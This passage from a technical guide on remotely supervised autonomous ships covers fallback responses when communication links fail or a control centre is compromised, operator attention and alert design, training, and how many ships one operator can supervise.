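Assigning authority clearly doesn't help when the ship can't reach anyone who holds it. The example ship may get no response from shore because both communications links have failed, the operator is busy, or the owner has cut off the remote operations centre after intruders got in. In every case the ship keeps moving, and at 12 knots it covers 2 nautical miles in ten minutes. The owner therefore has to decide beforehand what the ship does while nobody is responding.

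The software has to distinguish a failed link from an absent operator. A regular signal between ship and shore, often called a heartbeat, stops when the link fails but continues when the operator leaves the desk, because the computers keep exchanging it. The owner therefore needs one timer for the link and another for the operator's answers. If only the operator is silent, the ship can still call a second operator or the master, and slowing down may be enough until one of them answers. Neither timer will help if intruders control the centre, because they can answer the ship on time.

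### Fallback, contingency plans and the unsafe state

IMO sets out the order of events in paragraphs 8.3 to 8.5 of Part II of the MASS Code. A ship enters a fallback state when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, even in a degraded state. The fallback response is the actions and procedures for entering that state, staying in it safely and recovering from it. If the ship deviates further than its fallback states allow, a contingency plan begins, which may involve tugs, the coastguard or another centre.

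This sequence is meant to prevent an unsafe state. A ship is in an unsafe state when faults or failures have taken it outside its envelope and it has not reached a fallback state. A system is also in an unsafe state when it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident.

If the example ship loses both links on the open coast and slows to 4 knots, as its owner planned, it is in a fallback state. If its engine then stops and the current carries it towards shallow water, the centre follows the contingency plan and calls a tug. If the software had frozen and the ship had carried on at 12 knots instead of slowing, it would have been in an unsafe state.

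Waiting times need care under this definition. The example ship's envelope for the open coast requires one link in use and one in reserve. If both fail and the ship waits three minutes before reacting, it spends those minutes outside its envelope without being in a fallback state, which is unsafe on a strict reading. The owner can avoid this by adding a degraded state to the envelope, such as "no contact for up to three minutes". The envelope needs a similar entry for losing only the reserve link. Otherwise, the ship would have to go into fallback even though the link in use still worked.

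Under the Code, the owner should define each fallback response in advance, in a way testers can check, and assess its risks. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The form for the ship's record includes the conditions for entering each fallback state, the response and, if there are several states, the order in which the ship tries them.

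The formal definition of "fallback state" applies to the whole ship, but the Code's chapter on system design uses the term for a system that keeps working at reduced performance after a failure. Elsewhere that would be called a degraded state. An owner should keep to the formal definition.

### Stopping, holding, anchoring, continuing or finding refuge

DNV GL, now DNV, listed possible responses in a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The study covered ships with operators aboard and used the term "minimum risk condition" for roughly what IMO calls a fallback state. Its ten examples range from staying moored to beaching the ship in a controlled way. The study's example ship has five main options once at sea.

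| Option | What it needs | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Room to lose speed, and open water downwind and down-current | Near shallows or in a traffic lane |
| Hold position | Working propeller, rudder and bow thruster; a reliable position; moderate wind and current | In a traffic lane or a narrow channel |
| Anchor | Suitable depth and seabed, room to swing, and an anchor that releases automatically | Over cables or pipelines, or in a traffic lane |
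| Continue slowly | Working steering, sensors and collision avoidance, and enough clear route ahead | Close to a harbour or ferry crossing, or with faulty sensors |
| Head for a refuge | Everything needed to continue slowly, plus an approved route and somewhere to stop at the end | Where the refuge lies across heavy traffic |

Stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous because following ships may not expect an obstacle there. Under COLREG, a stopped ship is still under way unless it is anchored, aground or tied up, so it may have to give way to a vessel crossing from starboard. It cannot give way if it stopped because its software could no longer navigate. It may also drift, and a current of 2 knots would carry it one nautical mile in half an hour.

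Holding position prevents the drift but relies on more equipment. DNV GL assumed that a cargo ship with an ordinary propeller, a rudder and a bow thruster could do it by pointing into the wind or current and adjusting its propeller and thruster. It warned against confusing this with the more capable positioning systems of offshore vessels. An 80-metre ship that has to point into a crosswind may also lie across the lane it was following.

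Anchoring needs no engine power once the anchor holds. Under the Code, software or a remote operator should be able to release the anchor in a fallback state. Remote release is useless during an outage, so the example ship needs automatic release. COLREG also requires ships to avoid anchoring in narrow channels and traffic separation schemes where they can, which limits its use in some of the places where the ship might most need to stop.

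A ship that continues slowly can still steer, and other vessels can predict where it is going. A ship that heads for a refuge will have a safer place to wait, but it may leave its voyage plan, and the master cannot approve a change while out of contact. The owner therefore has to prepare the refuge routes, and the master has to approve them, before the ship sails.

DNV GL recommended ranking the options so that the ship tries the next one if the first fails. In congested waters, at least two should be available at any time. The last resort must normally be an option that the ship can keep up indefinitely. For the example ship, that rules out continuing slowly, because the route ends, and probably holding position, because the fuel runs out. Anchoring is the best candidate, so the owner needs to know where along the route the ship can anchor.

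The program that carries out the response should also be separate from the one that may have failed. DNV GL wanted it independent of the main navigation system. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a backup processor with simpler software that monitors the main one. If the main processor stops sending data on time or gives an order that looks dangerous, the backup cuts the main processor's power, steers for the nearest safe point and notifies the control station. This works well when the main program freezes. Dangerous orders are harder to handle, because the simpler program has to be right when it overrules the more sophisticated one. It should do so only on narrow grounds, such as a course that leads into charted shallows.

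### A lost link before the ferry crossing

Suppose both links fail when the example ship is 3 nautical miles from the ferry route. The ferry-crossing phase, which requires both links, begins 2 nautical miles from the route. At 12 knots, the ship enters that phase in five minutes.

If the owner has set a waiting time of 10 minutes, the ship travels 2 nautical miles before it reacts. For the last five minutes it is in a phase it had no permission to enter, and by the time it reacts it is five minutes from the ferries.

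With a waiting time of three minutes, it covers 0.6 nautical miles and then slows to 4 knots. The remaining 0.4 nautical miles to the start of the crossing phase take another six minutes. The link therefore has nine minutes to recover before the ship has to stop and hold position, and the ship never enters the crossing phase. (These figures leave out the distance it needs to lose speed, which the owner would have to measure.)

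The ship should time the loss of contact from the last message it received, not from when the software decides that the link is dead. If the software waits for 30 seconds of missed heartbeats before it starts counting, a ship moving at 12 knots travels an extra 185 metres before the time runs out.

One waiting time cannot suit the whole voyage. The table gives illustrative times and responses for a lost link in each phase.

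| Where the ship is | Waiting time | Distance covered | Response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open coast, 12 knots | 3 minutes | 0.6 nautical miles | Slow to 4 knots on the approved route; hold position before the crossing phase | Anchor in the nearest area surveyed for it |
| Ferry-crossing phase, at least half a nautical mile before the ferry route, 12 knots | 30 seconds | 185 metres | Stop before the ferry route and hold position | Turn back and anchor |
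| On the ferry route or closer to it than that, 12 knots | 30 seconds | 185 metres | Continue across, avoiding ferries, then hold position on the far side | Stop, warn the ferries by radio and call for a tug |
| Harbour approach, 6 knots | 5 seconds | 15 metres | Stop and hold position at the edge of the channel | Anchor if clear of the channel; otherwise call for a tug |

At the ferry crossing, the right response changes within a few hundred metres. The ship should stop if it has not yet reached the ferry route, but if it is already on the route, it should get clear first because stopping there would leave it in the ferries' path. The half-mile boundary is valid only if trials show that the ship can stop within the 740 metres left after the 30-second wait.

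The ship can wait the least time for a response in the harbour, because the operator is steering there and a lost link leaves nobody at the helm. On the open coast, software continues to avoid other ships when the link is lost, though the operator can no longer veto its actions.

A ship in a fallback state should be able to notify its remote operators, but it cannot if the link has failed. Because the ship's response is set in advance, the operator can still work out what the ship is probably doing, tell the coastguard where to expect it, and check that position against the identification signal that coastal stations receive. The centre also needs its own deadline for starting the contingency plan, because the alert that the ship has failed to enter a fallback state may never arrive.

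When the link returns, the ship should stay in its fallback state until the operator has looked at the traffic. It should discard any order delayed in transmission, because a turn that was right before the outage could be dangerous nine minutes later.

### What the link has to deliver

In the Code's chapter on connectivity (Part III, Chapter 17), IMO asks for a connection adequate for safe operation, taking into account bandwidth, data integrity, reliability, resilience and delay, but gives no figures. The owner has to propose the figures, and the centre's record includes the performance that the administration accepted.

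The ship should still have all the communications capacity it needs after any single failure. Suppose the harbour approach needs 8 megabits a second for video. Two links of 5 megabits a second provide 10 together, but they don't meet the requirement because either one alone is too slow. Two faster links wouldn't meet it either if they shared a power supply or an antenna cable, because one fault could disable both.

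When capacity falls, the connection should carry the most important data first, in the order set out in the concept of operations. For the example ship, steering orders and alerts go before video. The owner should also have the connection monitored against its stated requirements and have measures ready for poor performance as well as complete loss. A slow connection can be worse than a lost one: if the video delay in the harbour grows from half a second to five seconds, the ship moves 15 metres before the operator sees it, even though every heartbeat still arrives. Excessive delay should therefore trigger a fallback state, just as a lost connection does.

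The Code calls for engines and electrical systems that support the fallback states and tolerate a lost or inadequate connection. An engine controller that shuts down when it loses contact with shore would leave the ship unable to hold position.

### When the centre is compromised

A compromised centre may keep sending orders. Under the Code, the ship and centre should check that data comes from an authorised, authenticated source, but an intruder at an authorised desk can pass that check, so the Code also calls for early detection of a breach. Once the owner has isolated the centre, the example ship must ignore every order from it, including an order to leave its fallback state.

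No waiting time is needed in this case, because the silence is deliberate. The ship can go straight to the response for its current phase, or another secure location can take control. IMO allows that location to be the ship itself, but the example ship has nobody aboard, so people would have to travel out to it. The ship should be able to stay in its fallback state for as long as it takes to restore secure communications. The Code sets no maximum time for this, so the security plan should state how many hours the ship's fuel and batteries will last.

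An attacker can also exploit the fallback response. If the ship always stops after three minutes without contact, anyone who can jam its links can choose where it stops. Continuing slowly to a prepared holding area is harder to abuse, because the owner has chosen the place. But jamming may also block satellite positioning, in which case the ship needs radar or another way to find the area and stay there.

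### Letting an AI model choose the manoeuvre

Predefined responses work for situations that somebody foresaw. For example, a ship whose only instruction is to hold position will do so even if a boat is burning next to it. Christensen and colleagues designed their vision-language system for such cases.

The system draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths across open water on one image from a forward-facing camera. The model returns a path number, or zero to hold position, with a brief explanation for the operator. The boat follows the path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model returns no answer or an unusable one, the boat holds position.

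The 40 test scenes came from one harbour, with 10 each of a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, while an AI image editor added the fires and signs. Another AI model scored the tested models' descriptions of the hazard, what it implied and what to do. The highest-scoring model averaged 0.87 out of 1 but took 59 seconds. A faster one scored 0.83 in less than six seconds.

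Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, taking the majority of three answers, picked an acceptable path in 27 of the 40 scenes, with a typical delay of 16 seconds. Always holding position, the obvious default, would have been acceptable in only 18 scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 20. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the model's advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

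In simulations of the 10 fire scenes, the chosen path took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer. Results for the chosen path ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away.

The models did worst where lives were most clearly at stake. Nearly two-thirds of the answers about diver's flags and 30% of those about people in the water fell in the weakest quarter of all answers, compared with about 1% of those about fires. Models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy, and some then gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down, without identifying the hazard. An operator reading that advice could easily believe the model had interpreted the scene correctly.

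Christensen and colleagues also made five runs with a five-metre boat in a sheltered harbour. Someone triggered the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to respond, and all five participants took control and brought the boat in safely. An 80-metre ship would be harder, because it travels 185 metres in 30 seconds at 12 knots and cannot follow a path drawn for a five-metre boat. The system relied on one camera, made one decision without revising it, and was not tested at night or in rain. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may recognise more.

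A more basic obstacle to using this system in an outage is that it reached its models over a network. A ship that lost its connection would lose the model too and hold position. In this form, the system can fill in when an operator is slow to respond, but not when the link fails. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing smaller models that could run aboard, which would remove the dependence on the network.

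### Can an override be immediate if the link can fail?

Under the Code, an operator should be able to take control immediately, but an operator ashore cannot do this while the link is down. A critic could fairly conclude that a ship with nobody aboard cannot always comply.

The override requirement has become easier to meet. The 2024 draft that Christensen and colleagues worked from required a navigation system that people could override "at all times". The adopted text drops that phrase and requires override from locations "where control of navigation can be exercised". During an outage, the centre is arguably not such a location, so the ship may meet the requirement even though nobody is supervising it.

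The stronger reply is that the safety case, the documented argument that the ship is safe enough, should rely on the fallback response instead of the operator during an outage. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* makes this argument for remotely driven road vehicles. Because a reliable enough connection is almost impossible to guarantee, the paper proposes limiting such vehicles to conditions in which they can carry out a risk-reducing manoeuvre without the remote driver.

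The paper's example is an automated car that calls a remote driver to guide it through roadworks its software cannot handle. If the connection fails halfway, neither the driver nor the software can bring the car to safety. The example ship has the same problem in the harbour, where the operator steers because the software is not approved to. The owner should therefore let the operator steer only where a separate system can stop the ship and hold it safely without help.

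This reply holds only if the fallback response suits the surroundings. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that when a car lost its connection on a city street, braking in a straight line could be unsafe if another vehicle was behind it. Stopping a ship wherever it happens to be can also be unsafe, depending on what is around it.

Relying on fallback also depends on outages being rare. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, or about 105 outages of five minutes each. Adding a second link of the same quality would reduce this to about half a minute a year, but only if the two never failed for the same reason. Heavy rain or damage to a shared antenna mast can easily disable both. DNV GL recommended that failures expected more than once a year should not force a ship into a minimum risk condition. By that standard, an owner whose ship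 loses contact every month needs a better link or a different route before relying on fallback.

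## Keeping the supervisor informed and attentive

With better links and software, the example ship needs help less often, so its operator has less to do. An operator who has watched hundreds of correct turns also has little reason to study the next one. Suppose the software plans ten turns in each watch and gets one turn in 1,000 wrong. The operator then has one bad turn to catch in every 100 watches, or about one every seven months at 15 watches a month.

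In the MASS Code, IMO recommends designing watchkeeping duties "to maintain operational attentiveness", but does not explain how. Research on other kinds of automation, much of it older than autonomous ships, suggests that operators cannot stay attentive by willpower alone.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge examined how automating most of their work affects industrial plant operators. Experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The example ship travels six nautical miles in that time. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm system has to do the basic monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system isn't working. A ship's operator has the same problem when the software overlooks a fishing boat.

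An operator who is only watching also has a poorer picture of the situation. People who control a process by hand remember the latest readings, but they also carry predictions and half-made decisions in their heads, such as "the ferry will pass ahead, but the tanker behind it may not". This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who comes to the desk because of an alarm hasn't had that time.

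Skills fade as well, particularly the judgement of how much to move a control and when. A practised plant operator changes a setting with a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching, the operator of the example ship might order too much rudder, wait to see the effect and then have to steer back. The operator might also be unable to tell whether an odd response from the ship came from a fault or a badly judged order. Takeovers tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

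Automation can hide a fault while it develops. If the example ship's steering gradually weakens, the software can compensate by applying more and more rudder, and the ship's track looks normal until the rudder reaches its limit. Bainbridge proposed that automation monitor its own controls for unusual movements, so the ship should raise an alert when it needs far more rudder than usual to hold its course.

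Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys, either without help or with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Depending on the condition, the program gave advice, acted if the participant approved, acted unless the participant vetoed, or acted alone. Then it failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

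People with poorer awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had relied on automation could still report what was in front of them, but they understood less of what it meant. This loss of understanding was smaller when people kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out an answer to receiving one. Choosing a route for a car is much simpler than supervising a ship in traffic, but the experiment included both approval and veto. It suggests that operators can have correct information on screen and still not understand the situation.

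Endsley and Kaber then ran simulation trials with 30 people in which the automation failed several times (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). People recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the task for them, as the software does on the example ship. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the general pattern an "automation conundrum", in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as automation becomes more reliable.

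Requiring approval for every turn would not necessarily keep operators alert, because they could start approving turns without checking them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared manual control with three aids that had different degrees of automation. People did their main task and a side task better with the aids. Only the most automated aid made it harder to return to manual control, but people failed to check the aids properly whatever the degree of automation.

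Evidence from ships is still thin. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, screened more than a decade of research and found only eight empirical studies that met their criteria. In one of these, Li and colleagues (2025) had each operator manage two vessels remotely. Operators performed best at a moderate workload. Time of day and experience affected the results considerably, but task difficulty made little difference. Experienced operators found the work less demanding but took longer over it, apparently because they were more cautious.

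Longer monitoring barely affected performance in the ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues, but the longest period tested was 30 minutes, about when Bainbridge expected attention to fail.

### What the screen has to show

The operator of the example ship needs to know what the ship has detected, what its planned actions are, what the software's confidence level is, which mode the ship is in, who has control, and how close the ship is to its limits. The table shows an invented display for the ferry crossing.

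| What the operator needs to know | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What the ship has detected | Four vessels on a chart, the live radar and camera pictures beside it, and shading where the sensors cannot see |
| What it intends to do | The planned track behind the ferry, the expected passing distance and a countdown to the turn |
| How sure it is | "Ferry identified. Small object ahead: boat or buoy" |
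| Which mode it is in | "Software is avoiding collisions. You can cancel any turn" |
| Who has control | "Centre A, desk 2. Both links working" |
| How close it is to its limits | "Four vessels nearby, limit five. Visibility 3 nautical miles, minimum 2" |

The Code covers some of this. Remote operators should know the state of the link, which systems they can control and where control currently lies. Software should give them accurate, unambiguous information and timely updates on each task. These provisions don't cover the uncertainty in the software's conclusions. Operators should also know when the ship departs from its envelope, but they would have more time to prepare if they could see a limit approaching.

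The software's confidence is the hardest item to display without misleading the operator. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) includes a sketch of a screen with a certainty index of "98" beside the software's chosen route. An operator could read this as confidence in the identification of the other vessel or in the safety of the turn. The number also cannot account for a boat that the software has not detected, so it may stay at 98 as the ship turns towards one. Words attached to particular objects are more useful, and the operator can check the unfiltered radar and camera pictures for objects the software has missed.

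Users may not learn to spot sensor errors by themselves. In another of the eight studies, Westin and Lundberg (2025) surveyed 69 Swedish maritime pilots about a portable device that predicts a ship's course. The pilots valued the device and used it often, but many had taught themselves to use it, and they struggled to detect faulty sensor data. Younger and less experienced pilots trusted the device more.

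### Screens for an operator who has been away

Porathe sketches an interface for an operator who is attending to something else when an alarm sounds. A window opens with a brief overview of the situation, the software's assessment of it and simple tools for intervening. In a crossing, a solid green line marks the chosen turn, dashed green lines mark other turns that comply with the collision regulations, and yellow and red lines mark turns that don't. The operator can select a different line with a click or, as a last resort, take over with a joystick. A timer counts down until the software will act alone.

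Porathe developed the idea further in 2023, adding the weather and an icon of the other ship as it would look from the bridge, so the operator doesn't have to work out which way it is facing. Porathe also argues that the software should never hand control to an unprepared person. Porathe's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments.

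Porathe acknowledges that the window won't open if the software has not recognised a problem, and that a wrong diagnosis will waste time by filling the window with irrelevant information. The 2021 design is also untested, because pandemic restrictions ruled out interviews or trials with users. It is a sensible list of what to try, but an owner cannot use it as evidence that operators will understand an encounter in 75 seconds.

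Porathe also proposes that the centre run a copy of the ship's decision-making software, fed with the same data. If the link dropped, the copy would keep running for a while and show the operator what the ship was probably doing. This forecast would soon go out of date, particularly if another vessel changed course. The screen would therefore need to mark it clearly as a prediction and show the time of the last real data, or the operator might mistake it for a live picture.

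Madsen and colleagues (2025; also reviewed by Saghafian and colleagues) had nautical students and licensed navigators use a collision-avoidance system in a simulator. They added layers of labels, diagrams and simulations showing how the system reached its decisions. These explanations improved participants' awareness, especially of what would happen next, and made them more satisfied with the system. But too much explanation sometimes made people passive, possibly because a detailed justification looks like a finished answer, so the operator reads it instead of watching the traffic.

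*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, proposes that the system estimate the operator's workload and awareness and use them to select what to explain and when. This could prevent overload, but it makes the display less predictable. If a warning about sensor quality disappears, the operator can't easily tell whether the sensors have recovered or the system has hidden the warning because it estimates that the operator is too busy. A fixed basic screen, with explanations available on request, is easier to learn and to test. Anything that affects whether the operator should intervene belongs on the basic screen.

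Moving a ship's bridge equipment into an office also does not solve the problem. Man and colleagues (2018) studied people monitoring six cargo ships from shore with ordinary electronic charts, radar and video. According to Saghafian and colleagues, the unadapted tools reduced awareness, slowed decisions and made people more inclined to accept the automation's output. The people ashore had difficulty verifying what the displays showed because they had no window to check them against.

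Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have tried to restore some of that experience with a remote workstation called Prometheus. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how they developed it through seven rounds of design and testing, using operators' comments, usability tests and measurements of operators' bodily responses. The workstation began as a single screen in a van and became a cockpit with a 225-degree display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. The researchers tested it with the small autonomous ferry milliAmpere1 and reported better awareness, lower mental load and more efficient operation.

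The workstation should be most useful when an operator is steering, as in the example ship's harbour approach. Directional sound could also help with the lookout's duty to listen by letting the operator hear which side a fog signal came from. On the open coast, an operator with an immersive display is still watching an almost empty sea, and the NTNU trials do not show that panoramic screens keep an operator attentive through a long, quiet watch.

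### One alert for one situation

Since nobody can watch for every rare event, alerts have to bring the operator's attention back. Chapter 13 in Part II of the Code applies the principles of IMO's existing standard for bridge alerts, which ranks alerts by urgency. Emergency alarms rank highest, followed by alarms, which require immediate attention and action. Warnings are for conditions that are not yet dangerous but may become so, and cautions are for unusual conditions that the operator should know about.

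IMO also wants at most one alert per situation, where practicable, and as few high-priority alerts as possible. Each alert should help the operator understand the consequences and work out what to do, and at least its cause should be available on request. The sound should lead the operator to the right desk. Other desks may display the alert but may not be used to acknowledge it, and they should show when the operator in charge has done so.

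Suppose mist forms around the example ship at 02:10 while it is on the open coast. In a poor design, alarms for two camera faults, a classification fault, a design-domain fault and a speed restriction all sound at every desk within ten seconds. One of them reads "ALARM 4417: EO CLASSIFIER CONF < 0.60". The operator has to silence five alarms before thinking about the mist, and a colleague at another desk may silence some of them first. A better design would give one alert, before the cameras reach their limit.

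| Part of the alert | Wording |
|---|---|
| Priority | Warning |
| Situation and cause | Mist. Visibility is 2.2 nautical miles and falling |
| Consequence | In about 4 minutes, the cameras will no longer identify vessels reliably. Radar may miss small boats |
| What the ship will do | Slow from 12 to 8 knots when visibility falls below 2 nautical miles. Stop and hold position if it falls below 1, in about 24 minutes at the present rate |
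| What the operator can do | Check the radar picture. Order 4 knots now if small boats are likely |
| Where to acknowledge | Navigation desk, within 30 seconds |

If the mist thickens, the same alert can escalate from a warning to an alarm, so the operator does not have to work out whether a new problem has appeared. The wording also separates what the ship will do anyway from what more the operator can do. An alert that reads only "reduced visibility" leaves the operator unsure whether the ship is already slowing down.

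Combining alerts is risky because the software has to judge correctly whether they share a cause. If one camera breaks as mist arrives, a single alert about mist could hide the fault until the weather clears. The operator should be able to open the combined alert and see the separate signals behind it, and a fault that does not fit the common cause should have its own alert.

The blackout on the cruise ship Viking Sky shows why an alarm message should state what the fault could lead to. Porathe presumes that the engine crew did not realise the morning's brief low-oil alarms could lead to a sudden shutdown. One message saying that oil was repeatedly low on all four generators, and that they might shut down in heavy seas, would have been harder to dismiss than 18 separate alarms. Porathe suggests that the screen should also have offered the option to defer the shutdown, since sheltered water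 was only half an hour away. Keeping the engines running could have damaged them, but after they shut down, the ship came within about its own length of running aground.

An alert also needs a backup in case nobody responds. For fires, the Code calls for a secondary alarm to sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship if nobody acknowledges the first signal. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" for rare events that operators must notice quickly, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. The example ship's unanswered alerts go to a second operator, because more sounds at an empty desk would not help.

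### Watching all the time or waiting for a call

The review of 100 studies distinguishes two roles for a remote supervisor. A backup operator follows the information from the ship and decides whether to take over. An operator on standby waits until the system signals that it needs help.

Operators on standby don't have to stare at a quiet screen, and they can rest or do other work. But they know little about the traffic when a call comes, and no call comes for a boat that the software has missed. An owner who counts on human supervision to catch missed boats therefore cannot rely on standby. An operator who watches continuously may see such a boat, although the chance falls as attention fades.

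An attentive operator can also respond sooner. The example ship's 180 seconds include 30 to reach the desk and 75 to understand the situation. An operator who is already at the desk and has been following the traffic might need only 30 seconds to understand the situation, which reduces the total to 105. That is still five seconds too long for the small-craft encounter at 12 knots, where only 100 seconds are available. The owner cannot assume the shorter time for a whole watch, because an operator whose attention has lapsed may respond as slowly as one who was away from the desk.

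The owner can use each arrangement where it suits the voyage. On a quiet stretch of open coast, where trials show that the software reliably detects small boats, an operator could be on standby and check the traffic at set times. At the ferry crossing, the operator should watch continuously, starting early enough to build up a picture of the situation. If that takes 15 minutes, the operator should start three nautical miles before the crossing phase begins. If the crossing phase lasts 20 minutes, the operator has to concentrate for 35 minutes in total. That is slightly longer than Bainbridge's half-hour, but the traffic at a ferry crossing gives the operator more to attend to than an empty display would.

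Requiring the operator to press a button or fill in a log every few minutes would do little to keep them attentive. Pressing a button shows only that somebody is at the desk, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more demanding check is to ask the operator which vessel will pass closest, before the screen shows the software's answer. The operator then has to work out the answer, an activity that Endsley and Kiris found automation takes away.

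Such questions need to be occasional. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Planting false failures in the live system to keep operators alert would also be a mistake, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

### Training and practice

Under paragraph 14.4 in Part II of the Code, remote operators need training in remote operations on top of their STCW-level qualifications. They have to demonstrate that they can do the work, not just attend a course. When assigned to a ship, they should become familiar with its equipment, its procedures and their own routine and emergency duties. The ship's required drills, including any specialised emergency training, should extend to the centre where appropriate.

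These provisions do not specify how often operators should practise taking over or steering by hand. A flag administration may also accept experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent to sea service when an operator renews a certificate. An experienced officer could therefore spend years watching software steer and still hold a valid certificate. Bainbridge saw a similar danger in early automated plants, which relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, because their successors would never have had that experience.

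Bainbridge's preferred remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Operators of the example ship already get some practice, because one of them steers it through each harbour approach. The owner should rotate that work among them instead of giving it all to one specialist. However, harbour work at 6 knots does not prepare anyone to avoid a ferry at 12 knots. Operators could also steer for 20 minutes on a clear stretch of coast while the software warns of close approaches, if the ship's envelope includes a mode for this.

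Many operators may welcome manual practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. If an owner never schedules manual practice, bored operators may switch to manual control on their own, at times and in traffic that nobody has approved.

Porathe doubts that operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could manage full manual control. They could instead order a course and speed, or move points on the planned route, and leave the detailed steering to the software, with a joystick for emergencies. Operators would then need less skill on the open coast, but they would still have to judge which course is safe. They would also need to practise with the joystick, because the software may be the reason for the takeover.

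Supervisors need a simulator to practise for emergencies that are too dangerous to rehearse at sea. A simple simulator can teach the ship's basic behaviour, such as how far it travels after an order to stop. Training supervisors to respond quickly and accurately requires a realistic one, with the centre's actual controls, the delay on the link and the ship's slow turn. Trainers should include faults that develop gradually, because supervisors cannot learn to notice such changes from a still picture of a screen.

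No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so operators also need general strategies, such as slowing down early and comparing the radar with the cameras. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover. An exercise with an unfamiliar fault and no matching checklist would give operators practice at thinking for themselves.

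Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. If the example ship needs 20 takeovers a year and ten operators share the work, each operator averages two a year. A drill every fortnight would add 26 per operator. Some drills should be held in the middle of the night, since Li and colleagues found that time of day affected performance more than task difficulty did.

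## Deciding how many ships one person can supervise

A well-trained operator supervising one reliable ship has a lot of spare time, and the obvious way to use it is to add a second ship, then a third. This saves money, but it is the easiest way for oversight to become nominal, with a named person responsible for watching a ship but unable to intervene in time. If the owner of the example ship adds five sister ships to the same desk, all six still have the same software, the same override button and, on paper, the same supervisor.

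A ratio of ships to operators means little without knowing what the operator does. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers (2025)* describes work ranging from instructing a whole fleet to controlling one ship directly. Nobody can steer six ships at once, so one person can supervise six only if the software steers nearly all the time.

### What the ratio is worth

The figure of six ships per operator comes from MUNIN, a European research project that studied an unmanned bulk carrier between 2012 and 2015. *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014) sets out the project's staffing assumptions. One centre would look after 100 ships. Each group of 30 ships would have five operators, a supervisor, a relief operator, an engineer, a captain and a "situation room" for handling one ship in trouble.

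Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative assessment*, estimated the cost of a centre supervising 90 ships. At any time, 15 operators would be on duty, along with three back-up operators, three supervisors, three engineers and three captains. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about 5.7 employees, allowing for holidays, training and absence. Including 15 planners and administrators who work only during the day, the centre would employ 169 people.

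Their pay would come to USD 10.4 million a year, or about USD 116,000 per ship, compared with USD 945,000 saved on each ship's crew. Rent, power, software and training would add less than USD 10,000 per ship, so pay would make up almost all of the cost of supervision.

With one operator per ship, the same centre would need 513 operators instead of 86. At its average staff cost, this would add about USD 290,000 per ship per year, though that figure is somewhat too high because operators earn less than captains. The owner would still save money on crew. But Kretschmann and colleagues estimate the bulk carrier's total financial advantage at USD 7 million in present value over 25 years, and the extra operators would reduce it by about USD 3 million at a discount rate of 8%.

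The ratio matters more for a small ship, which has fewer crew to replace. Suppose the example ship would otherwise employ 12 seafarers, half of them on leave at any time. A desk for this ship alone needs 5.7 operators, nearly half the number of seafarers it replaces. If three ships share the desk, each accounts for 1.9 operators.

Avoiding boredom is another argument, apart from cost, for having one operator supervise more than one ship. Porathe, writing in the shipping magazine Hansa (2021), expects boredom to be a greater risk than overload once autonomous ships work well. A second ship might keep an operator more alert than a single one that never needs help. This supports giving operators a moderate workload, but not as many ships as they can handle on a quiet day.

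### Six ships on an empty ocean

MUNIN's ratio applied to ships in deep water. Near the coast, a team would board and take over, so the operator ashore would not usually have to supervise a port approach. Porathe, who worked on the project, describes an operator monitoring up to six ships "during relaxed conditions". The number would be lower in complex waters and probably one for mooring. The example ship spends its whole voyage in coastal waters with nobody aboard, so its owner cannot use MUNIN's figure of six as a starting point.

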